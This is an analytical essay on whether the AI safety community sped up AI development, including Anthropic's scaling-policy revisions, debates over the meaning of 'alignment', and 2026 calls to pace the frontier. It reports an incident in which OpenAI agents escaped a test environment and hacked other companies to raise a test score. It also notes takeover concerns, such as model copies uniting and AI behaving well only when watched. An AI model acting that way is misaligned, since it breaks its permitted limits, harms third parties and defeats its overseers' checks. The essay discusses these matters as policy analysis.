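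This applies the same-baseline rule well, because research that prevents havoc may also remove an obstacle to growth. Marks had partly anticipated it by pointing out that very capable models are valuable even if they aren't well aligned. Microsoft, for example, released Sydney even though it was poorly aligned. So without alignment research, AI would probably have behaved worse and spread somewhat more slowly, though we don't know how much more slowly.

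Marks also had a reason to care about small improvements. He hopes that each generation of AI can help people make the next one safe. This works only if every generation refrains from taking over and is useful enough to help with its successor. Suppose there are five generations and each has a 90% chance of meeting both conditions. The plan then has a 59% chance of success. If research raises each generation's chance to 92%, the plan's chance rises to 66%.

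Ngo replied that nobody gets a reliable signal of how close an AI is to taking over, so a company can go on believing the plan is working until it fails. He compared the people in charge to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only because the Indians were divided. Copies of the same model might be able to unite much more easily.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought that in most cases "we 'got lucky'" rather than having done something well. Marks accepted that there had been plenty of luck and that it was important to separate it from achievement, but neither went through the list of benefits to do so.

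It looks like luck that models reason in readable steps. They began to do so largely because it improved their performance, so people who wanted only capability would probably have made the same change. Models' reluctance to cause harm looks more like an achievement, since researchers deliberately trained them to have it, though a company worried about its reputation might have done something similar.

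Ngo declined Marks's request to analyse the benefits, which would have meant relying on counterfactuals he doesn't trust. In his exchange with Lukas, he wanted the community to treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker had shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising an employer's strategy. Lukas replied that he saw no great alternative to people doing their best to work out what would have happened. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm by a good margin, but he didn't estimate either.

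Ngo's rule would protect people from being fooled by a clever excuse, but it would also lead them to overlook real benefits. A doctor who prevents an epidemic, for example, can defend her work only by appealing to an epidemic that never happened. The rule also applies to critics, who can't show that the harm outweighed the good without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Ngo accepts this, so he makes the judgement charge instead.

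### The weapons engineer

Ngo compared the race to build AI to the years before the First World War, when leaders in each country had reasonable-sounding arguments for arming. He imagined people in the most important positions in the war machine, each with a "SAFETY" banner above the desk and a fluent explanation of how they were making war less likely.

Marks thought this applied mainly to people who want their own side to win, such as those who speed up Anthropic so it can beat its rivals. It might not apply to a medic who wishes the war would stop. He thought a less flattering comparison was closer to the situation in AI, that of an engineer who improves weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make the army more effective.

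Ngo liked this analogy and extended it. In his version, a group that wants to prevent war in 1905 talks so much about the power of modern weapons that several governments set up new research departments. Some of the group's leaders join these departments and develop weapons so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars. From then on, people who worry about war usually go to work on targeting. The group can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying, so it can't act together.

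The analogy also shows why the balance is so hard to calculate. Suppose an army makes 10 strikes that each kill 10 civilians. Better targeting halves the deaths from each strike, but because the weapons are now more useful, the army makes 30 strikes. Civilian deaths rise from 100 to 150. With only 15 strikes, deaths would have fallen to 75. The engineer can measure the deaths from each strike but has little idea how many more strikes the new weapons will lead to. Similarly, Marks can test whether a model behaves better but can't easily tell how much sooner its successor will arrive.

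He later tried to restate Ngo's view, saying that even if his own research was good for the world, doing it in the name of AI safety might lend credibility to companies that use the same name to recruit for capabilities work. He thought this made a lot of sense. Ngo replied that it was only part of the problem, and that he cared more about whether people who judge their own work to be good are using reasoning that is easy to corrupt. Neither had quantified any benefit at that point in the discussion.

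### How much of the good anyone has measured

The best data are on capacity-building. In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed people who were doing important work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked without prompting for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding, a quarter named university groups and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. This is good evidence that such programmes change careers, although the answers are self-reported and the team had funded many of the programmes. The results don't show whether the changes were good, and the respondents included employees of AI companies.

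Someone from MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, reported that its former students take eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. Another commenter on Bergal's post argued that even an equal split would help. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But this assumes that the new recruits are average. The community's largest effects on capabilities came from a few unusual people, so a programme that produced 500 ordinary safety researchers and one person with Dario Amodei's effect on capabilities might not do more good than harm. People in safety jobs can also advance capabilities, as the developers of RLHF did.

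The evidence that the community raised public awareness consists mostly of statements. One defender, commenting on *What just happened?*, argued that company leaders' talk of extinction gives campaigners a hearing, and that without it anyone warning a senator would look like "a total outsider". The effect of the leaders' statements is undocumented. The forum sceptic thought that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar, and that rapid progress might have led popes and governments to speak up anyway. Politicians also listen to these leaders because they run the companies that are ahead, so a defender who counts their influence as a benefit also has to consider what they did to gain it.

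The largest benefit that anyone has put a figure on is money, and most of it has not been donated yet. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In 2026, one effective altruist estimated the pledged amount at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given in its entire history, and expected much of it to go to causes such as global health. But the founders are that rich because investors expect Anthropic to build extremely powerful AI, and if the critics are right about what such AI will do, there may be little time to spend the money.

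## Standards that changed after the fact

Some of Anthropic's early supporters expected it to study powerful models without pushing the frontier. Its defenders now credit it for what it does as a frontier company. Either standard can be fair, but anyone who switches from the first to the second because a company failed the first ought to say so.

People who replace a test after failing it, without saying so, are shifting standards. Suppose a council builds a bypass to reduce traffic in the town centre, but the traffic doesn't improve. If the council then celebrates the bypass for bringing shoppers to a retail park, it has shifted standards. To update honestly, it would have to state the old standard, admit that the bypass failed to meet it or that the standard was wrong, and explain why the new one is better.

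But people can also drop every inconvenient promise while announcing and explaining each change, so it matters whom the changes help. Someone who sets a rule under uncertainty may make it too strict or too lax. If both mistakes are equally likely, the chance that six corrections in a row all loosen the rule is one in 64. A correction that goes against its maker's interests is better evidence of honesty.

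### Whether Anthropic would push the frontier

Anthropic's case for itself rests on the belief that developers can change how dangerous AI is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends heavily on how they train, test and protect their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. In this view, if several companies can build powerful AI, it helps if one of them is careful, because it can study the strongest models and show rivals that safeguards are affordable. Anthropic calls its hope that rivals will copy its safeguards a "race to the top".

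A company could do much of this from slightly behind the frontier, and in March 2023 Anthropic seemed to be trying to. It wrote in a statement of its safety views that it generally didn't publish capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the best public models had nearly caught up. The delay gave OpenAI the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

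Some people understood Anthropic to be promising more than it published. Remmelt Ellen had the impression that it wouldn't release models much more capable than ChatGPT and competing products. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Amodei intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities, and regrets that Amodei never discussed this publicly. Ngo thinks that if he had, employees and the wider community could have responded when Anthropic started pushing the frontier. But these accounts describe impressions and private intentions, and the wording Anthropic published, such as "generally" and "thoughtful", left it free to do almost anything.

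In April 2023, a month after that statement, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. This plan is hard to reconcile with staying behind the frontier, unless Anthropic expected its rivals to improve just as quickly.

In July 2023 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers came to prefer for large projects, followed in March 2024. That October, Anthropic was the first to release an AI agent that could operate a computer's browser. Ellen lists these releases as evidence against the company but concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art. Anthropic had therefore arguably kept its early promise, though nobody had written down how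 far beyond the state of the art it could go without breaking it.

The change can be reasonably defended. Releasing Claude in 2022 might have started the public race, whereas by 2024 several large companies were already racing and another good model would have added less. Anthropic could have announced that it had once meant to stay behind and that ChatGPT had removed most of the reason to do so. If Ngo is right that Amodei never made the original intention public, nobody could hold him to it or ask why he had dropped it. The change also made Anthropic richer. It looks more like shifting standards than any other change in the company's history, though it also has the weakest evidence that a standard existed.

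Ngo adds that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI did a lot to create the race that Anthropic now cites as its reason for competing, and thinks the company ignores this in public. People who helped cause a problem may still be the best people to fix it, but they should explain their part in it before they ask for more trust.

According to Ngo, no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the change by August 2026. He suspects it happened too gradually for them to react. They may also have approved of it, or never thought the company had promised anything else.

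### The pledge to pause

Anthropic was much more explicit about pausing. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons. It grouped these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

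The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the dates and reasons for later changes. These are the main ones:

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | What it added | Its reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three; no automatic safeguards for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent tests crowded out better ones; self-copying at that level didn't need the safeguards |
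| March 2025 | The promise to define tests for each safety level before reaching the one below it | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in levels |
| May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users was a bigger risk |
| February 2026 | The pledge to pause whatever rivals did | Regular risk reports, some with outside review | A careful company that paused alone could leave careless ones to set the pace |

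Anthropic tightened some of its standards and loosened others, so it wasn't simply excusing itself. But most of the additions were things to measure or publish, while several of the cuts removed something that could have delayed a model.

The 2025 changes look worse than the one that got the most attention. In May 2025 Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its third security standard had to protect against. The company's explanation may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied the third level's safeguards to a model.

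Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level that month without having defined the fourth, although it had promised in 2023 to do so first. When a journalist asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024, but the changelog dates the decision to drop the promise to March 2025. Since even the company's spokesperson pointed to a different revision, outsiders had little chance of noticing the change.

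### Why Anthropic dropped it

In February 2026 Anthropic openly described its new policy as a change from the old one and published a long explanation, including a list of what had worked (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the old policy had pushed it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that the idea had influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

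Anthropic also admitted that other parts of the plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act. But tests couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed one. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

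The higher levels might also require safeguards that no company could provide alone. The RAND Corporation had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic pointed out that it could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. This is a good defence against the accusation of shifting standards, because redefining the levels would have let Anthropic claim it had kept its word, whereas admitting the change brought it a lot of bad publicity.

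Its main argument was that a careful company could raise the risk of catastrophe by stopping. Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first dangerous AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the careful one builds it and 20% if the careless one does, so the overall chance is 12.5%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 20%.

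But the careful company could make the world safer by stopping if the careless one, with no rival close behind, took enough extra care to bring its own risk down to 10%. Hoffman made this argument about races in 2017. It is weaker when several other companies are still competing, as they are now, because one company dropping out would do little to ease the pressure on the careless one. Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it depends on how rivals would respond.

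A problem with Anthropic's explanation is that competition wasn't new. Its founders had left one AI company to start another, and they knew in 2023 that rivals might not pause when they did. Anthropic also says it recognised then that it might not be able to provide the later safeguards alone. The original policy covered that case, because it required a company that couldn't meet the requirements to stop. Between 2023 and 2026 Anthropic learned that governments were slow and tests were ambiguous, which makes a lone pause less likely to lead to a general one, but it already knew that a lone pause would let competitors get ahead.

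Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are pulling ahead and pausing looks foolish. By its own account, Anthropic dropped its promise before this had happened, because it thought it was likely to happen.

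The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic builds a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is taking good precautions, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival. Anthropic can still choose to delay alone, as it did in November 2026, but no rule required it to.

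Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and May 2026, bringing the total since 2023 to eight. The company has always called the policy a living document, so nobody can fairly accuse it of hiding that the rules might change. But people who took jobs there because of the pledge may have assumed it would still be in place when the company needed it.

### What the critics say

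Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. By the three-part test, though, Anthropic did much of what an honest updater should do in February 2026. It named the old standard, said what had failed and argued for the new one. The announcement hurt its reputation somewhat, but the change relieved it of a potentially enormous burden.

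Ellen criticizes Anthropic's whole history and thinks no later safety work could make up for the time the world lost when the company's founders scaled OpenAI's models and then started a competitor. This is mostly the net-harm charge, but Ellen also challenges one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge, that governments were slow to act.

In 2024 Anthropic declined to support the original version of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue AI companies over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted penalties to depend more on actual harm, because nobody yet knew what the best safety practices were. It gave the bill lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor then vetoed it. Anthropic had hoped its voluntary rules would lead to binding ones, yet it asked for weaker rules when a legislature proposed some. It isn't to blame for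 everything governments failed to do, but it should mention this request when it explains why that hope failed.

The post *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* questions whether the pledge was ever firm. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, the post argues that Anthropic never worked out how it would decide to stop scaling. It also argues that investors have too much influence over Anthropic's board and over the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors and which the board consults before approving changes to the scaling policy. If these criticisms are right, supporters overestimated the pledge in 2023, and Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested.

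The same post reports that Anthropic put secret clauses in severance agreements to stop former employees from criticising it, and backed off only after OpenAI got into trouble for doing the same. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. That rule makes Anthropic easier to criticise, so the change goes against the company's interests, even if the company made it under pressure.

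Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group that studies AI's effects on society, argues that Anthropic never had a good standard to abandon. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms such as fraud and chatbot errors. She calls its earlier reputation a "veneer of safety". Her objection is about what Anthropic should have promised, so it would apply even if the company had kept every promise it made.

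The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had warned for years about extinction from AI, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and sought regulation that serves its own interests. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, and that the share sale raised over $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

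Anthropic announced the February decision and defended it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word fits the changes of 2025 better. The accusation of racing is harder to dismiss, because someone who believes self-improving AI could escape control needs a very good reason to build it quickly.

The signatories don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who runs a computing company. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identifies Verdon with e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs his own AI company, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped bring language models to DeepMind, also signed.

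People with such different aims can sign the same text because it holds Anthropic to its own claims. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) likewise describes its target as the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. It's reasonable to object to false advertising. But a company that never promised to be careful would pass this test, however reckless it was, so the test is little help in judging which company is most dangerous.

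Amodei had answered similar criticism a month earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he defended the race to the top with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as holding back its model Mythos for four months for safety and refusing business from companies under Chinese control. These sacrifices count against the claim that safety was only branding. They don't show that Anthropic stayed behind the frontier, since it had to build an unusually capable model before it could hold one back. Amodei's November essay also defends the newer standard.

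In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for taking bold stands that required real sacrifices, but thinks it could be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. Defenders who show only that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI are holding it to an easier standard than the one it set itself in 2023.

### How "alignment research" widened

The community also changed its standard for what counts as alignment research. Differential progress depends on this standard, because people can't tell whether alignment is ahead of capabilities unless they know what counts as alignment.

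In *What just happened?*, Ngo traces the change from MIRI's early theory. In 2015 Soares described that work as a search for what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. Paul Christiano then argued that researchers could usefully study AI made with existing methods, without first discovering something fundamental about intelligence. By about 2018, he and others were proposing forms of scalable oversight, ways to help people supervise an AI whose work they can't check by themselves. Christiano proposed combining many AIs, each imitating a person, to answer questions too hard for any one of them. He hoped that if each imitation was safe, the combination would be too.

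Ngo complains that the engineering soon had little to do with this theory. Christiano's safety argument relied heavily on imitation, but the papers that followed added reinforcement learning because it made the models perform better. Anthropic then set out to make an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo thinks "helpful" brought capabilities research into alignment and "harmless" brought in political judgements. One of Anthropic's papers gave examples of harm that included gender bias and calling mentally ill people crazy. A later one listed six kinds of harm, and Ngo considers only one, leaking personal information, clearly free of politics.

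Whatever one thinks of the politics, an assistant can pass this test and fail the older one. Developers can test whether a chatbot is polite by asking it questions and reading the answers. They can't test in the same way whether an AI much cleverer than they are would stay under control, because it might behave well only while they were watching. Many researchers at OpenAI hoped that filters and monitoring for ordinary products would lead to protection against catastrophe. That may yet happen, but success with ordinary products isn't evidence that developers can prevent a catastrophe.

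People used the wider meaning of "alignment" openly. Christiano defended his approach in public, and Anthropic said in its first paper what it was trying to build and why. The wider meaning also benefited those who adopted it, because people who feared AI could take well-paid jobs making products and still call the work alignment. But a term's meaning can widen without anyone being dishonest, since each new researcher may use it as colleagues do.

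A problem arises when people use the narrow meaning of "alignment" to raise support and the wide one to report progress. Suppose donors who fear extinction see spending on alignment rise from $1 million to $10 million. If $8 million of that pays for making chatbots follow instructions better, spending on the problem the donors care about has only doubled. In Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, the largest group was about improving human feedback, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

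Sam Marks replied to Ngo that progress on alignment nearly always helps companies sell AI, which implies that the line between alignment and capabilities was never sharp. If so, researchers who made useful products didn't break a standard that earlier researchers had kept. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks alignment research used to be of no help to companies.

Marks's point doesn't show that all alignment research is equally mixed, since a blurred line still leaves some clear cases. A method for catching an AI that is secretly working against its developers does less to improve an ordinary chatbot than training the chatbot to give answers that people prefer. Marks's point also weakens the original plan. If the line was always blurred, people should never have assumed that a project was safe to pursue because it was called "alignment."

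### When critics change the test

Ngo has changed his standard too. He says he tried for some time to rescue the distinction between alignment and capabilities, but concluded while writing his essay that the term "alignment research" was too corrupted to keep. He now favours research done by people of high integrity and aimed at deep scientific understanding. He invites readers to check whether he sticks to this standard or explains any change.

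Ngo has announced and explained the change, though he gave up little by making it, because the theoretical research he already liked does well by the new standard. Integrity is also hard to measure. Ngo's examples include Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company. Jan Kulveit objected that if Kokotajlo had had even more integrity and foresight, he wouldn't have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Ngo's standard may therefore reward people for leaving a company that, by the same standard, they shouldn't have joined.

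Ellen also judged Anthropic by more than one standard. Ellen set out to judge the company by its original reason for existing and conceded that its early releases were arguably consistent with that reason, but then argued that being less reckless than OpenAI is still reckless. Ellen then criticised the company's military contracts using a broader definition of safety that includes harm to people alive today. But Ellen stated that definition at the start, told readers who rejected it that those parts would be less useful to them, and warned that the case was one-sided.

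The Center for AI Safety was less clear about its change. Its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, published soon after Anthropic dropped its pledge, described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to weaken them further. By November the center was condemning Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". A company can be caught in a race and also be reckless, but the center had offered an explanation that applies to every company in the race and then singled out the one that had made the most promises.

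## What people changed after accepting the charge

People who accept part of the charge can close a project, keep an idea to themselves, leave a job or slow a company down. These actions are useful evidence because they usually require some sacrifice. But people also make sacrifices for unrelated reasons, so the reasons they gave at the time matter.

### The Lightcone offices

Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley, California, in August 2021 for people working on catastrophic risks. About 500 to 600 people used it. In January 2023 Habryka and Ben Pace told them it would close that March. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) puts the cost at about $110,000 a month for rent, food and contractors, plus $75,000 a year in staff time, or roughly $1.4 million a year.

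Habryka said the office was only worth running if the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted that for some time, and much more so after Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. He thought there was too high a chance that helping the community grow was bad for the world. His reasons included the community's part in founding the three AI companies and his guess that RLHF research had brought a surge of investment into AI. Pace shared some of these doubts but also had more ordinary reasons, such as the time it took to run two sites.

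Habryka had listed many of his worries in October 2022, before FTX failed and a month before ChatGPT came out. He expected RLHF to lead to products that would draw a lot of money into AI research. He also feared that much of his own work had done harm, especially his effort to make LessWrong look respectable. Influential people were asking him to delete posts and comments, or warn their authors, on subjects that included OpenAI's apparent lack of interest in alignment. Habryka wrote this almost four years before Ngo claimed that the community was afraid to criticise OpenAI, which makes it good evidence for that claim.

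He was also suspicious of his own motives. He felt alienated as the community became more professional, and he noted that people who feel this way often invent "fancy rationalizations" for preferring the past. So we can't tell how far the charge itself led him to close the office. The closure also hurt safety research, since three organisations had their main office there.

### Keeping ideas private

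MIRI had acted much earlier, announcing in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet, at a time when other researchers were quietly discussing how people might misuse their work.

In *2018 update: our new research directions*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, used two comparisons to explain why a theory of alignment might or might not speed up AI. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of how large rounding errors could be, makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Probability theory helped researchers discover machine learning, although people can build a program that recognises cats without thinking much about probability theory. Soares thought MIRI's work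 might turn out like either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

Soares also had reasons unrelated to the race. He thought MIRI would work faster if it didn't have to explain half-formed ideas, and its researchers reported thinking more freely at private retreats. He expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

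The policy probably did little to slow AI. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's theories, and MIRI never got far enough to make the kind of discovery it worried about. Jan Kulveit's group and Janus probably gave up more, because they kept quiet about ways to improve language models that other people later found and used. Their restraint is harder to verify, since the evidence is mostly what people said afterwards.

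MIRI also said in 2018 that it would leave outreach to others, but it later reversed this. In a March 2023 essay in TIME, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, and in January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. MIRI was responding to the failure of its research plan, and said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It didn't say that its earlier publicity had helped to start the race.

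That earlier publicity makes the change awkward. Habryka's 2022 list included the worry that talking about alignment had mainly made people excited about AGI. MIRI can answer that a call to stop AI is less likely to be mistaken for an advertisement than a book about how powerful AI could become. But Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

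Ngo is more enthusiastic about the pause campaigners than about most of the community, because they have been willing to confront powerful people. But he doubts that they understand politics well enough to avoid helping someone gain dictatorial power. Carl Shulman, an influential researcher on AI risk, objects that the public's willingness to pause is limited and would do more good if used later, when AI is more dangerous. Ngo is sceptical of this, as he is of most arguments about the best moment to act.

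### Leaving the companies

Resigning doesn't always slow the race. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and started a competitor. Christiano and Irving went from AI companies to government, and in *What just happened?* Ngo gives them only a little credit for this, because they were exchanging one kind of power for another. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up more when he left OpenAI, since he risked most of his money to be able to criticise it.

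In August 2026, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move to the frontier. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on 8 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he no longer wanted to contribute to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

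Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed the company was trying its best. The two men disagreed about the company despite agreeing about the danger, so a person's decision to stay there is poor evidence of how worried they are.

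In resigning, Coxon came closer than most to accepting the charge, because he described his own work as contributing to the race. But he was talking about the race in 2026, not how it began.

### What the companies did in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

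A week after the announcement, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and one signatory from Anthropic wrote that he didn't consider the current pace dangerous.

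A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), has 1,134 named or anonymous signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The list later grew to 1,386. Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. Other signatories had helped start the race, including Amodei, who led the scaling of GPT-3, and John Schulman, whose team developed ChatGPT.

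None of the signatories' 70 comments mentions a past contribution to the race. Many describe the race as a situation everyone is caught in. The closest to an admission came from a Google engineer, who worried that his company was contributing to race dynamics. People don't usually confess in a petition to the government, and signatories who did might have discouraged others from signing. But Schulman and Amodei could have written elsewhere about how their own good intentions had contributed to the race, and their account would have helped anyone designing rules to restrain it.

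In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of more capable misaligned agents might do. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

He also implicitly defended the past. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, which he compares to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, lost time in those years didn't matter much, and the speed premise is weak for everything he did at OpenAI.

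His argument applies better to laboratory research than to politics. He now wants extra time for public debate and for governments to negotiate, but both could have begun in 2023 with the models of the day. The tools that he and the other signatories asked for in July might also have existed by then. One person Alexander spoke to in 2023 thought that even researchers already had plenty to study in GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

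Amodei makes his clearest acknowledgement in his November essay, where he writes that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards safety, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this tension over six years, but that its record still validates the strategy. He concedes that Anthropic speeds AI up, but not that this has done more harm than good. His account of how he came to this strategy goes from his early work on AI's risks to the founding of Anthropic and skips the years in which he scaled up OpenAI's models.

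### What a six-week delay is worth

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

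A commenter asked whether Anthropic's pause might only mean that it had finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage of the same models. Outsiders can't rule this out. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic has also started giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so they may eventually be able to check.

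Even a genuine delay may not slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland describes a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can begin in January with better methods than it had in November.

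Lifland expects more from Anthropic's other announcement, that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every company. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

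| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

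These figures all depend on one model of how AI will develop, and Lifland stresses that his are highly uncertain. His figure for the 14-day wait assumes the wait continues throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The longest delay in the table is about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei says would help. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he needs to stop.

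Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer by one to four weeks. By those figures, the training delay would roughly make up for his research but not for ChatGPT. Days gained now may be more valuable, since he also guessed that one day with very powerful systems was worth about two in 2023. The delay would then be worth four to six days of 2023, still less than a week, his lowest estimate for ChatGPT.

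The delay was still genuine. Anthropic gave up time in a close race, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause even if others didn't, and a company that has practised a short delay may find a longer one easier. But Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard for the next model and never offered it as amends, so he shouldn't get credit for making them.

### The norms Ngo proposes

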